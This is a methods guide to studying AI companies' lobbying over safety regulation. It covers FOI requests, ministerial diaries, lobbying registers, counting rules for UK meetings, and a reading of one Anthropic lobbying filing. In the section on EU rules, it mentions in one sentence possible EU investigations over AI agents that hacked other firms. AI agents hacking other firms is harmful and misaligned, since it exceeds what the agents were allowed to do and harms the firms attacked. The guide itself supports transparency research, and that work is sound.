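# Using public records to study AI industry influence on safety regulation

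## What public records can show about AI industry pressure

Governments keep records of their dealings with companies, and in many countries the public has a legal right to see some of them. Researchers, journalists and campaigners use these records to study how AI companies try to shape their own regulation. For example, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents that TIME magazine obtained from the European Commission to show that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for lighter duties under the European Union's draft AI Act. In the month before the article was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had toured world capitals and publicly called for AI regulation.

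Most work of this kind draws on four types of record. A freedom of information (FOI) request is a legal demand for documents that a public body holds. It can produce emails, minutes and lobby papers, which are documents in which a company or trade association tells officials what it wants a rule to say. These show what a company asked for and how officials responded, but not what the body withheld or what nobody wrote down. Ministerial diaries are published records of whom a minister met, when and on what subject. They show who got a meeting but not what anyone said in it. A lobbying register is an official database in which lobbyists or their clients report who the lobbying is for, its subjects and its cost. It helps researchers trace money but reveals little about what the lobbyists argued. Employment and ethics records, such as notices of new jobs and declarations of shareholdings, show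 who has moved between a government post and an AI company, or owns part of one, but not what the person did with the connection.

The records are more useful together. For example, a researcher who finds a meeting in a diary can request its minutes by name and date, which is far better than requesting "everything about AI".

### The rules at stake

The biggest target is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment delayed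 the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

General-purpose models got no such delay in enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December over AI agents that hacked other firms. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, tells providers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act. It is voluntary,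 but companies still lobbied over its drafting.

Australia has no rule of this kind. Its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. A researcher studying Australia has to explain why the government never adopted a rule, which is harder than explaining why it changed one.

In its 2024 manifesto, the UK Labour Party pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Labour government's first King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, weakened this to an intention to "seek to establish" such legislation. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and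 Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to inspect models or halt their release.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a UK AI bill and has set no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models. The report leaves open whether Reynolds got that worry from a company, from officials or from nobody in particular, but a researcher can look for its source in diaries and FOI releases.

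In the United States, states set the rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Congress passed neither a federal counterpart in 2025 nor the ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to strike a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anyone studying lobbying over these rules therefore needs both state and federal records.

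### Access, influence and capture

Reports on AI lobbying often confuse access, influence and regulatory capture, which need very different evidence. Access is contact between a company and officials. It gives the company an opportunity to influence them, and a diary entry is enough to prove the contact. Influence is a change in a rule or decision that would not have happened without the company's action. To show influence, a researcher has to say what the government would have done otherwise, which no document records. The best available substitutes are comparing drafts from before and after the contact and checking carefully who else wanted the same change. Regulatory capture is a state in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. A claim of capture needs the same evidence as a claim of influence, plus a defensible view of what the public interest was.

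Testimony from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is a good test of these definitions. On 30 November 2026, he put four principles for AI safety to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs: human control, transparency from developers, independent verification, and AI for good. The MP Liam Byrne asked whether the leading labs would go along with them. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied that the principles drew on direct conversations with the labs, including Anthropic, and that some people in the AI world had said "intervention is needed".

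The labs had access to Burnham, who made the decision and volunteered that the access mattered. That is much better evidence of influence than researchers usually get, but it isn't proof. Burnham also credited the government's own AI Security Institute and talks with other leaders, and might have said the same thing without ever speaking to a lab. Capture looks doubtful on this evidence, since the principles call for developers to do more, not less. A sceptic could answer that principles for a summit in 2027 would burden the labs less than a British statute. That may be right, but we can't tell from the transcript.

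The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes up in its discussion of large technology companies. In the classic version, incumbents want strict rules because such rules keep newcomers out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as industry influence on policymakers that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence is a policy failure but not capture, and a good rule that a company persuaded a ministry to adopt is not capture either.

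This leaves plenty of room for contact that does no harm. Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential, mainly because companies know things about their systems that regulators don't. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its testing depends on voluntary cooperation. If the institute refused to meet AI companies, it would have much less to test. Companies also have a legitimate interest in rules that work. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that firms may help put technical staff into government because badly designed regulation is bad for business. A business that has to obey a rule also has a fair claim, like anyone else, to comment on it beforehand.

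Companies know more about their technology than officials do, which is a reason both to consult them and to worry about their influence. A former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials whom it had hired. They gave Congress useful information from real experts, mixed with points that suited the company. An official listening to that testimony cannot easily separate the two, and neither can a researcher reading it years later. Companies also use the word "capture" in their lobbying, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some that accuse others of it, because the accusation so often serves the accuser's interests.

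### Two maps of how capture works

Wei and colleagues built their map from 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly American and came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, with three from EU organisations and one from the UK. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was anonymous. The interviewer showed the experts a table of influence mechanisms drawn from the social science literature, asked them to add any that were missing, and then asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

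Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by telling them that regulation will make America lose an arms race with China, or by offering a company's voluntary safety policy as the template for a law. Advocacy, meaning lobbying and the socializing around it, came up in 13 interviews. Ten experts named academic capture, the use of funding, jobs and computing power to shape research. Nine named information management, where a company withholds awkward facts and shares flattering ones. Seven mentioned media capture, and seven mentioned status, the deference that officials show to technical experts and famous executives. Four mentioned donations and gifts.

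Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three talked about Stigler's classic story, in which companies use regulation against competitors. Most also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and people who cite the study for its list of mechanisms should mention this. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes capture hard to prove because its definition requires a public interest to measure the outcome against.

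The counts show how many experts considered a mechanism important in early 2024, when none of the three jurisdictions they discussed was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The counts do not measure how often companies use a mechanism or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and a printed list of mechanisms probably made the experts more likely to choose the items on it.

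Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, started from news coverage instead. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss press reports on AI regulation. With the help of earlier literature, they sorted what they found into 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (the revolving door, or officials who own shares in AI companies), market influence, "elusion of law", and influence over knowledge and public debate. The team then applied this taxonomy to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 that the experts had gathered, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

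The study found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles had none. The most common mechanisms were influence over debate and elusion of law. Almost half of the articles (49) also contained a narrative justifying the behaviour, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers need careful handling. Two people labelled each article separately, and on the first pass they chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label. That is a legitimate method, but a different team would very likely have reached a different total. The source of the articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles (about ten) and 3% of the Reuters ones (about two), while the revolving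 door appeared in 24% and 5%. The experts had collected stories about capture, so their higher percentages are expected. It also seems likely that routine wire reporting misses most lobbying, which would be a good reason to use public records.

The bigger difficulty is that this taxonomy counts a lobbying contact as a "capture mechanism" whether or not any rule changed. It also counts a company's breach of copyright law, which may have involved no regulator. Under the two-part definition that Wei and colleagues use, neither is capture unless a policy outcome accompanies it. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results cannot show cause and effect, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The counts alone don't support that conclusion. Some of their background is also imprecise. They describe Trump as having signed an order "banning" state-level AI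 regulation, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's law. The taxonomy is still valuable as a checklist of where to look, and it is longer than the one Wei and colleagues used.

The table below takes the main mechanisms from both studies and matches each to the record most likely to reveal it.

| Mechanism | Where a researcher could find it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and advocacy | Lobbying register; lobby papers in FOI releases | Lobbyists whom the register does not cover |
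| Private meetings | Ministerial diary; minutes in FOI releases | Calls, messages and dinners that nobody logged |
| Company involvement in drafting | Drafts and comments in FOI releases | Spoken suggestions |
| Revolving door | Employment and ethics records | What the person does in the new job |
| Officials' shares in AI companies | Ethics records | Holdings too small to declare |
| Political donations | Election-finance filings, outside the four kinds | Money that passes through groups with secret donors |
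| Threats to withdraw investment or services | FOI releases, if someone wrote the threat down | Threats in conversation |
| Agenda-setting | Briefings, slides and event invitations in FOI releases | Which ideas officials took away with them |
| Academic capture | FOI requests to public universities; funding statements in papers | Most private universities and think tanks |
| Information management | No public record, short of a leak or lawsuit | The facts that the company kept back |
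| Status, friendship, shared background | No public record | All of it |

Transparency laws target the mechanisms near the top of the table. Agenda-setting, which the experts named most often, leaves only fragmentary evidence, and information management leaves facts out of the record. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. A researcher can therefore learn something definite from a lobby paper, but little from finding nothing in all four kinds of record.

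The experts disagreed about how much disclosure achieves. Most doubted that transparency rules were enough to curb industry influence, and one thought that requiring legislators to disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Another cited the US Lobbying Disclosure Act as a law that works because the authorities enforce it strictly. A think-tank executive recalled dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Such events can currently be missing from all four kinds of record, and Wei and colleagues suggest that making hosts disclose them would increase accountability.

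## Counting meetings in ministerial diaries

Ministerial diaries are a good place to start because they are free, public and cover every industry at once. The number of meetings found depends heavily on the rules the counter chooses. In 2025, three news outlets counted British ministers' meetings with technology companies and published totals of 28, 161 and 15. All three could be correct, since the outlets counted different officials, companies and months.

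### What each government publishes

UK departments publish quarterly lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, under rules in the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025). A department has three months from the end of the quarter to publish, so a meeting becomes public three to six months after it happens. Each entry gives the minister, date, organisation and purpose. The purpose should name the main topics and any policy or law affected, and departments should normally avoid phrases such as "introductory meeting" and "general discussion". For a roundtable, the department should list every organisation, or use a collective name such as "roundtable with UK broadband providers" if a full list is impractical. Video meetings count, as do phone calls that replace a formal meeting.

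The rules for civil servants are narrower. Under the Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024), departments publish the meetings of permanent secretaries (the top official in each department), directors general, and finance and commercial directors. Other directors appear only if they are responsible for one of the government's major projects. A director who runs AI policy but no major project can therefore meet companies without appearing in any list.

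Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, declare only their meetings with senior media figures. The government confirmed this in a written answer to a member of the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The form that the technology department fills in for its advisers has a column for the "name of senior media figure" but none for companies (DSIT, 2025).

The European Commission publishes faster. Since late 2014, commissioners, their advisers and directors-general have had to list meetings with lobbyists online, normally within two weeks. In January 2025 the Commission extended this duty to its other managers and introduced minutes, which now accompany some entries. The minutes make the Commission's list more useful than a British one for learning what a company argued, although officials write them and decide how much detail to include.

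Australia's federal ministers don't have to publish their diaries, so anyone who wants to know whom they met about the mandatory guardrails has to request the diary under FOI law. New South Wales, by contrast, publishes quarterly summaries of its ministers' meetings. Queensland discloses ministerial diaries and requires lobbyists to record each contact with government and its purpose, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Lobbying regulation and reform*. But because the guardrails were a federal proposal, state diaries are unlikely to reveal much about them.

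The United States has no general federal requirement either. Researchers usually get officials' calendars through FOI requests to agencies. The Obama administration voluntarily published White House visitor logs, which show who visited whom but seldom why. The first Trump administration stopped this practice in 2017, and the Biden administration resumed it. The federal FOI law does not cover the president's closest advisers, so outsiders have little chance of seeing their calendars while the president is in office.

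### A worked example from the UK technology department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI policy in the UK. Peter Kyle became its secretary of state in July 2024, after Labour won the general election. The example below uses the quarterly lists of ministers' meetings that DSIT (2025) published for July 2024 to March 2025.

**Downloading.** A page on the government's open-data site links to all the DSIT files. A study of the whole government takes longer because departments publish ministers' meetings in 24 places each quarter, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Report on government transparency releases suggests “enormous room for improvement”*. Saving a dated copy of every file is worthwhile because departments revise them. DSIT last updated the list for January to March 2025 in August, after the June deadline.

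The entries need cleaning before they can be counted. The same company appears under several names. DeepMind is "Deepmind", "Google DeepMind" and "GDM", and OpenAI is also "Open Ai" and "OpenAi". One entry lists "Anthopi, Nividia, UC Berkley", so a search for "Anthropic" or "Nvidia" would miss it. Two entries in the file for late 2024 are dated October 2025. The file for early 2025 switches from year-first to day-first dates, so a spreadsheet may read 6 January as 1 June. Some cells separate organisations with commas and others with semicolons, and one list of investors has no separators.

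Other errors can only be found by reading the entries. In January 2025, the minister Chris Bryant met a group of privacy and consumer organisations, including Big Brother Watch and Which?, but the purpose column lists the UK Space Agency as the topic. Someone probably pasted in the wrong line. Company names can also disappear when a researcher copies the table from the web page, so the downloadable file is safer. For example, the rows for 9 July and 13 October 2024 can lose their company names. Both are probably Google meetings, and the counts below include them as such.

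The researcher also has to decide which companies to count as one. It makes sense to count Amazon Web Services as Amazon, and DeepMind and YouTube as Google. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent as Google, is harder to classify. Either choice is fine if the researcher writes it down and applies it consistently.

Kyle has 102 entries from July to December 2024. The table shows how many of them involve Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft under three rules for handling roundtables.

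| Counting rule | July–September | October–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in which one of the five is the only organisation | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Entries that name at least one of the five | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Appearances, with each company counted separately at each meeting | 18 | 9 | 27 |

The last rule gives a total 50% higher than the second, although both cover the same entries. Counting appearances is reasonable for comparing companies, but it exaggerates how often the minister met them. A company with one of twenty seats at a roundtable also gets much less of the minister's attention than a company that meets the minister alone. The best solution is to report individual and group meetings separately, as Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) does for several departments. One of its tables lists 26 meetings for Barclays, 4 individual and 22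 in groups.

Roundtables also create duplicates. Kyle and the junior minister Feryal Clark held a roundtable on AI regulation on 14 August 2024, and it is listed under both names. It may appear a third time in the list of senior officials' meetings from DSIT (2025), where the official Emran Mian has an entry for the same day with only seven of the organisations. Someone who relied on Mian's entry would think industry had dominated the meeting, with five of the seven seats. In the ministers' fuller list, industry has seven of 18 seats after merging Google and DeepMind. The other 11 went to eight universities, think tanks and research institutes, two regulators and a barristers' chambers.

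When two ministers record the same meeting, their entries don't always match. On 17 September, Clark and Bryant held two roundtables on AI and copyright, one mainly for technology companies and one for creative industries. Clark's entries list OpenAI with the technology companies, while Bryant's list it with the musicians and publishers.

**Classifying by sector.** To measure industry's share, the researcher first needs a denominator. Using all 102 of Kyle's entries would mix AI with space rockets and obesity drugs. Limiting the count to entries that mention AI in the purpose column leaves 29, which fall into these groups:

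- 16 name only companies, investors or trade bodies.
- 5 name only people, without employers, who turn out to come from industry. They include Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, and the investor Reid Hoffman.
- 3 mix companies with universities, research institutes or others.
- 3 are with independent researchers: two with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and one with the Ada Lovelace Institute.
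- 2 fit none of these groups: a meeting with the behavioural scientist David Halpern and a Financial Times conference.

Industry's share is therefore 55% if the researcher counts only the 16 clear cases, 72% after adding the people whose employers the file omits, and 83% after adding the mixed meetings. All three figures are accurate, so an honest report would give the range, or at least state the rule used for counting.

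**Choosing the topic.** The share changes again if only meetings about safety or regulation are counted. Only six of the 29 entries explicitly mention AI safety or AI regulation. Two are with companies alone (DeepMind and Anthropic), three are with Bengio or the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the sixth is the August roundtable. Clark's list for late 2024 has three more meetings about "AI safety", all with individual researchers. On this evidence, companies dominated Kyle's meetings about AI investment and opportunities but not the few meetings officially about safety. Six entries are too few to conclude much more, and companies could easily have raised regulation in meetings listed under other topics.

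### Why the published totals differ

| Published total | Government side | Industry side | Period | Group meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (The Guardian) | Kyle | People representing or close to technology companies | July–December 2024 | Includes at least one |
| 161 (Democracy for Sale) | Ministers, plus senior officials in two departments | Five companies and two lobby groups | July–December 2024 | Not stated |
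| 15 (Tech.eu) | Kyle | Seven companies | January–March 2025 | Left out |

The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) counts 28 meetings between Kyle and people "representing or advocating for" technology companies. The article doesn't define this group further, so nobody can reproduce the total exactly without knowing, for instance, whether it includes Tony Blair. If anything, the total looks low. Counting every entry that names a technology company, excluding telecoms, gives at least 35. The Guardian also found five meetings each for Google, Amazon and Microsoft and four for Meta, but the files show six for each company if DeepMind counts as Google.

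Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reached its total of 161 meetings by adding three counts. Ministers had 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office had 47 with the same companies. Ministers had another 24 with the lobby groups techUK and the Startup Coalition. Kyle held between 14 and 27 of the 90, depending on the counting rule, so other ministers held most of them. The total is a poor measure of Kyle's own contact with the companies, but it is a better guide than the other two figures to how much contact they had with the government.

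The article doesn't explain how it counted meetings with several companies or several ministers. Kyle and Clark both listed the August roundtable, which included four of the five companies and the Startup Coalition. If Mian's entry is for the same meeting, that roundtable could add anything from 1 to 14 to the total.

Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counts 15 meetings: four each with Google and Anthropic, two each with Amazon and OpenAI, and one each with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These numbers are easy to reproduce exactly from the DSIT file if the researcher counts only Kyle's meetings with one company at a time, treats Isomorphic as separate from Google, and excludes both a Google diversity event on 12 March and a large roundtable on 20 March that senior Google and Meta executives attended.

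Tech.eu compared the 15 with ten in the previous quarter, but it seems to have counted the two quarters by different rules. Only six of Kyle's entries from October to December 2024 are with one of the seven companies alone, and nine name at least one of them. A researcher could count a tenth by recognising the Meta executive Nicola Mendelsohn in a list of people that doesn't give their employers. Under a consistent rule, single-company meetings rose from 6 to 15, and all entries naming at least one of the seven rose from 9 to 17, so Tech.eu probably understated the increase.

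Comparisons between ministers are harder. The Guardian reported that Kyle met the sector nearly 70% more often than Michelle Donelan, a Conservative predecessor, which implies 16 or 17 meetings for Donelan over six months. But new ministers have many introductory meetings, and 15 of Kyle's 42 entries in the first quarter have "introductory" in the purpose column. A fair comparison would use both ministers' first six months in the job and include their total number of meetings. A Labour source told The Guardian that Kyle was also meeting more scientists, campaigners and victims. If he met every group 70% more often, technology companies' share of meetings did not rise. The article doesn't give the totals, but anyone with the older DSIT files could work them out.

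Kyle answered the criticism at a Google event in July 2025. He said that meeting technology companies "is the job", along with meeting regulators, founders, the creative sector and the families of social media's victims (Kyle, 2025, *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London*). He also described 28 meetings in six months as "around twice a week", but that is about once a week.

The reply is right that a technology secretary should meet technology companies, and a high count is not evidence of wrongdoing. But the reply doesn't address the complaint from UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, which told The Guardian that a handful of global companies get heard while thousands of smaller ones do not. Testing that complaint would require using the same files to count meetings with British start-ups and global companies separately. Neither this count nor the original one would show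 whether the meetings changed any policy.

### Industry's share in other studies

The best-known figure for the EU is from 2023, when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, calculated that 86% of high-level Commission meetings on AI that year were with industry. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act then, so the figure does not describe the Commission today. A new count would not be directly comparable, because the older lists covered only commissioners, their advisers and directors-general, while the lists since 2025 also include lower-ranking managers, who may meet a different mix of people.

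*The lobbying review* (2026), by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, covers meetings held by the UK's Department for Business and Trade from January 2023 to June 2024. The department recorded 2,480 meetings with 7,392 attendees. The review reports that 92% of the meetings were with corporations and 2% with civil society. A business department will naturally meet businesses, so showing that 92% is unusual would require a comparison with another department or period. The 2% is more worrying, since the department's decisions also affect workers and consumers.

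### Meetings that stay off the lists

Gaps in the official lists also affect every count, and the most visible problem is vague descriptions of a meeting's purpose. All 43 of Mian's entries for July to September 2024 list the purpose as "Stakeholder engagement". Seven of them, including separate entries for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, are dated 17 July, the day of the King's Speech in which the government softened its promise of binding AI rules. The entries don't show whether officials just phoned companies to explain the speech or discussed something more important.

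Transparency International UK found that entries in the purpose column averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025, down from 13 in comparable data for 2024. Entries in the Scottish lobbying register averaged 118. Longer entries would not fully solve the problem, because an accurate description can still omit the most important part of a meeting. DSIT described a September 2024 meeting with Amazon Web Services as an introduction covering "tech, competition, and online safety". Documents obtained by Democracy for Sale show that the company asked about the competition regulator, which was then investigating Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and that Kyle offered to "advocate" for Amazon. In April 2025 someone used diary entries to request the papers from five of Kyle's meetings, according to DSIT's *Response* (2025).

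Some meetings between ministers and companies also don't have to be declared. The Cabinet Office tells departments that they normally need not declare meetings at party conferences, because ministers attend those as politicians. Constituency meetings are exempt unless they affect the minister's government role. Speeches, receptions and seminars don't automatically count, but departments should declare them if the minister has a substantive discussion there. Departments make these judgements case by case, and they can leave out a meeting if an FOI exemption would apply to it. The public list doesn't mark these omissions.

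Advisers are a bigger gap in the records. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*, citing The Guardian, reports that Chandra, the chief business adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had 16 meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. The subjects included AI regulation. None of the meetings had to appear in a public list. The lists of ministers' meetings also omit the advisers and officials who attended. The Guardian reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser and an investor in dozens of AI companies, attended many of Kyle's meetings with AI companies in early 2025. None of Kyle's entries for those months name Clifford.

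Some meetings are missing from the lists even though the rules require departments to include them. In 2026, Spotlight on Corruption, Transparency International UK and Unlock Democracy examined the lists in a report for the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the UK's standards watchdog. Local Government Lawyer's account of the report mentions "significant gaps" where other sources prove that a meeting took place. Companies' posts, press photographs and the diaries of other departments can help researchers find missing meetings.

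The lists omit text messages and casual phone calls because the rules cover only meetings and the calls that replace them. In July 2026 the commission recommended that departments disclose lobbying over WhatsApp and at informal events, include all special advisers' meetings, and submit their lists monthly for publication within two months. If the government adopts these recommendations, the number of recorded meetings will jump, and a before-and-after comparison that ignores the rule change will make it look as if lobbying had surged.

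## Reading lobbying registers

Lobbyists or their clients fill in lobbying registers, while officials compile ministerial diaries, so a register can include lobbying that a department's lists omit. Some registers also show what the lobbying cost and which bills it concerned. But the rules vary so much that a company can file a detailed report in Washington every quarter and never appear in the British or Australian register, however much it lobbies in those countries.

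### Who has to register

| Register | Who registers | What they report | How often | Specific bills? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists | Amount, subjects, bodies contacted, lobbyists' names | Quarterly | Yes |
| California | Lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists | Payments, bills and agency decisions | Quarterly | Yes |
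| New York | Lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists | Pay and expenses, bills, whom they lobbied | Every two months for lobbyists, twice a year for clients | Yes |
| European Union | Anyone who tries to influence the EU institutions | Annual cost in a band, staff numbers, EU proposals | Yearly | Yes, the main ones |
| Germany | Organisations and firms that lobby parliament or the federal government | Annual cost in a band, staff, bills, position papers | Yearly for costs, more often for bills and papers | Yes |
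| United Kingdom | Consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries for a client | Clients' names | Quarterly | No |
| Australia | Firms that lobby the federal government for clients | Names of lobbyists and clients | When details change | No |

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying firms and organisations that employ their own ("in-house") lobbyists. A firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, and an organisation must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on in-house lobbying. The law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who meets senators twice a year therefore does not count as a lobbyist, even though those may be the company's most important meetings.

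The federal act doesn't cover lobbying of state governments, so a researcher studying SB 53 or the RAISE Act needs the state registers. California and New York both require filers to name individual bills. New York's legislature considered the RAISE Act under two numbers, S6953 in the Senate and A6453 in the Assembly, and a search should include both. Legislatures reuse bill numbers in each new session, so a search for "SB 53" needs a date range.

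Lobbyists need an entry in the EU Transparency Register to meet commissioners or senior Commission officials, or to get a long-term pass to the European Parliament, so the big technology companies register even though it is formally voluntary. They report costs once a year, so a burst of spending before an important vote can't be separated from the annual total.

Germany's register is the most useful of the seven for learning what a company wanted. Since March 2024, companies have had to name the bills they lobby on and upload the main position papers they send to parliament or ministries. German ministries help negotiate EU laws, so the uploads include papers on EU as well as German legislation. A Google paper on the EU's rules became public this way. In other countries, a researcher would usually need an FOI request to get such a document.

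The British and Australian registers cover only people who lobby on behalf of clients. A consultancy that contacts a minister for OpenAI has to list OpenAI as a client, but OpenAI's own policy staff can contact the same minister without registering. Neither register gives the subject of the lobbying or the amount spent on it. When the British government created its register in 2014, it defended this design by arguing that it is already clear whom in-house lobbyists represent. If a Google employee meets a minister, the department's list of meetings will name Google, but if a consultant does, the list might name only the consultant and not the client.

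The British and Australian lobbying registers cover consultants but not companies' own staff. Leaving out in-house lobbyists is justified only if published lists of ministerial meetings fully disclose those lobbyists' contacts with ministers. The British lists have large gaps, and Australia has no federal lists. Large AI companies can afford their own policy staff, so they depend less on consultants than smaller companies do. A researcher can therefore conclude almost nothing from a company's absence from either register.

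### One US filing, field by field

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 is a typical American filing. Anthony Cimino, one of the company's lobbyists, signed it on 20 July, the deadline for that quarter.

The form has a single box for the amount, which covers every subject in the report. Anthropic reported $1.97 million, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. A company's total should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms. The company also ticks one of three accounting methods. Method A, which Anthropic used in the previous quarter, follows the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Method C follows tax law, which also counts state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies that did the same work could therefore report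 different amounts.

The filer then picks issue codes from a fixed list and completes a separate page for each one. Anthropic chose seven: computers, science, defence, health, consumer issues, energy and labour. There is no code for AI, so a researcher looking for AI lobbying has to search the text of the filings.

The free-text field on each page lists the specific issues. Anthropic's computer page has 25 lines, of which nine are broad headings such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Twelve cite a bill by number, including the Chip Security Act and the GUARD Act, which concerns children's use of chatbots. The science page repeats all 25 lines, and the other five pages repeat some of them. Counting every line would give 76 issues instead of 25.

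One line refers to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. Anthropic may have had something new to discuss about it a year later, or may have copied the line from an earlier report. The form doesn't show whether a bill took up weeks of work or was mentioned only once.

The agency field lists both chambers of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The Pentagon is missing, although the report lists Pentagon procurement as a subject. Anthropic's lobbyists may have raised procurement only with Congress and the White House, or lawyers and executives who don't count as lobbyists may have dealt with the Pentagon directly. The form has no fields for dates or the names of the officials contacted. It also doesn't link agencies to bills, so a reader can't tell which of the 25 issues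 came up at the Treasury.

The names of the lobbyists are more informative. The computer page lists seven people, while the consumer page, which covers two bills on AI and children, lists only Leah Graham and Cimino. A researcher who wants emails about the export rule could ask the Commerce Department for its correspondence with the seven on the computer page during those three months.

The last column is for former government posts, and Anthropic left it blank for all seven lobbyists. Some of them may have worked in government anyway, because lobbyists have to declare posts from the previous 20 years only when they first register for a client, so the information may be in an older filing. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter gives one lobbyist's internship and staff job in a congressional office in 2024, but lists nothing for Rodney Davis,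 who spent ten years as a member of the House of Representatives.

### What the latest totals show

Anthropic's federal lobbying has grown quickly. The company reported spending $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to LegiList, a website that republishes the register. It spent another $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, which brought its six-month total above the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, far more than either.

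In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, again the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to the Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

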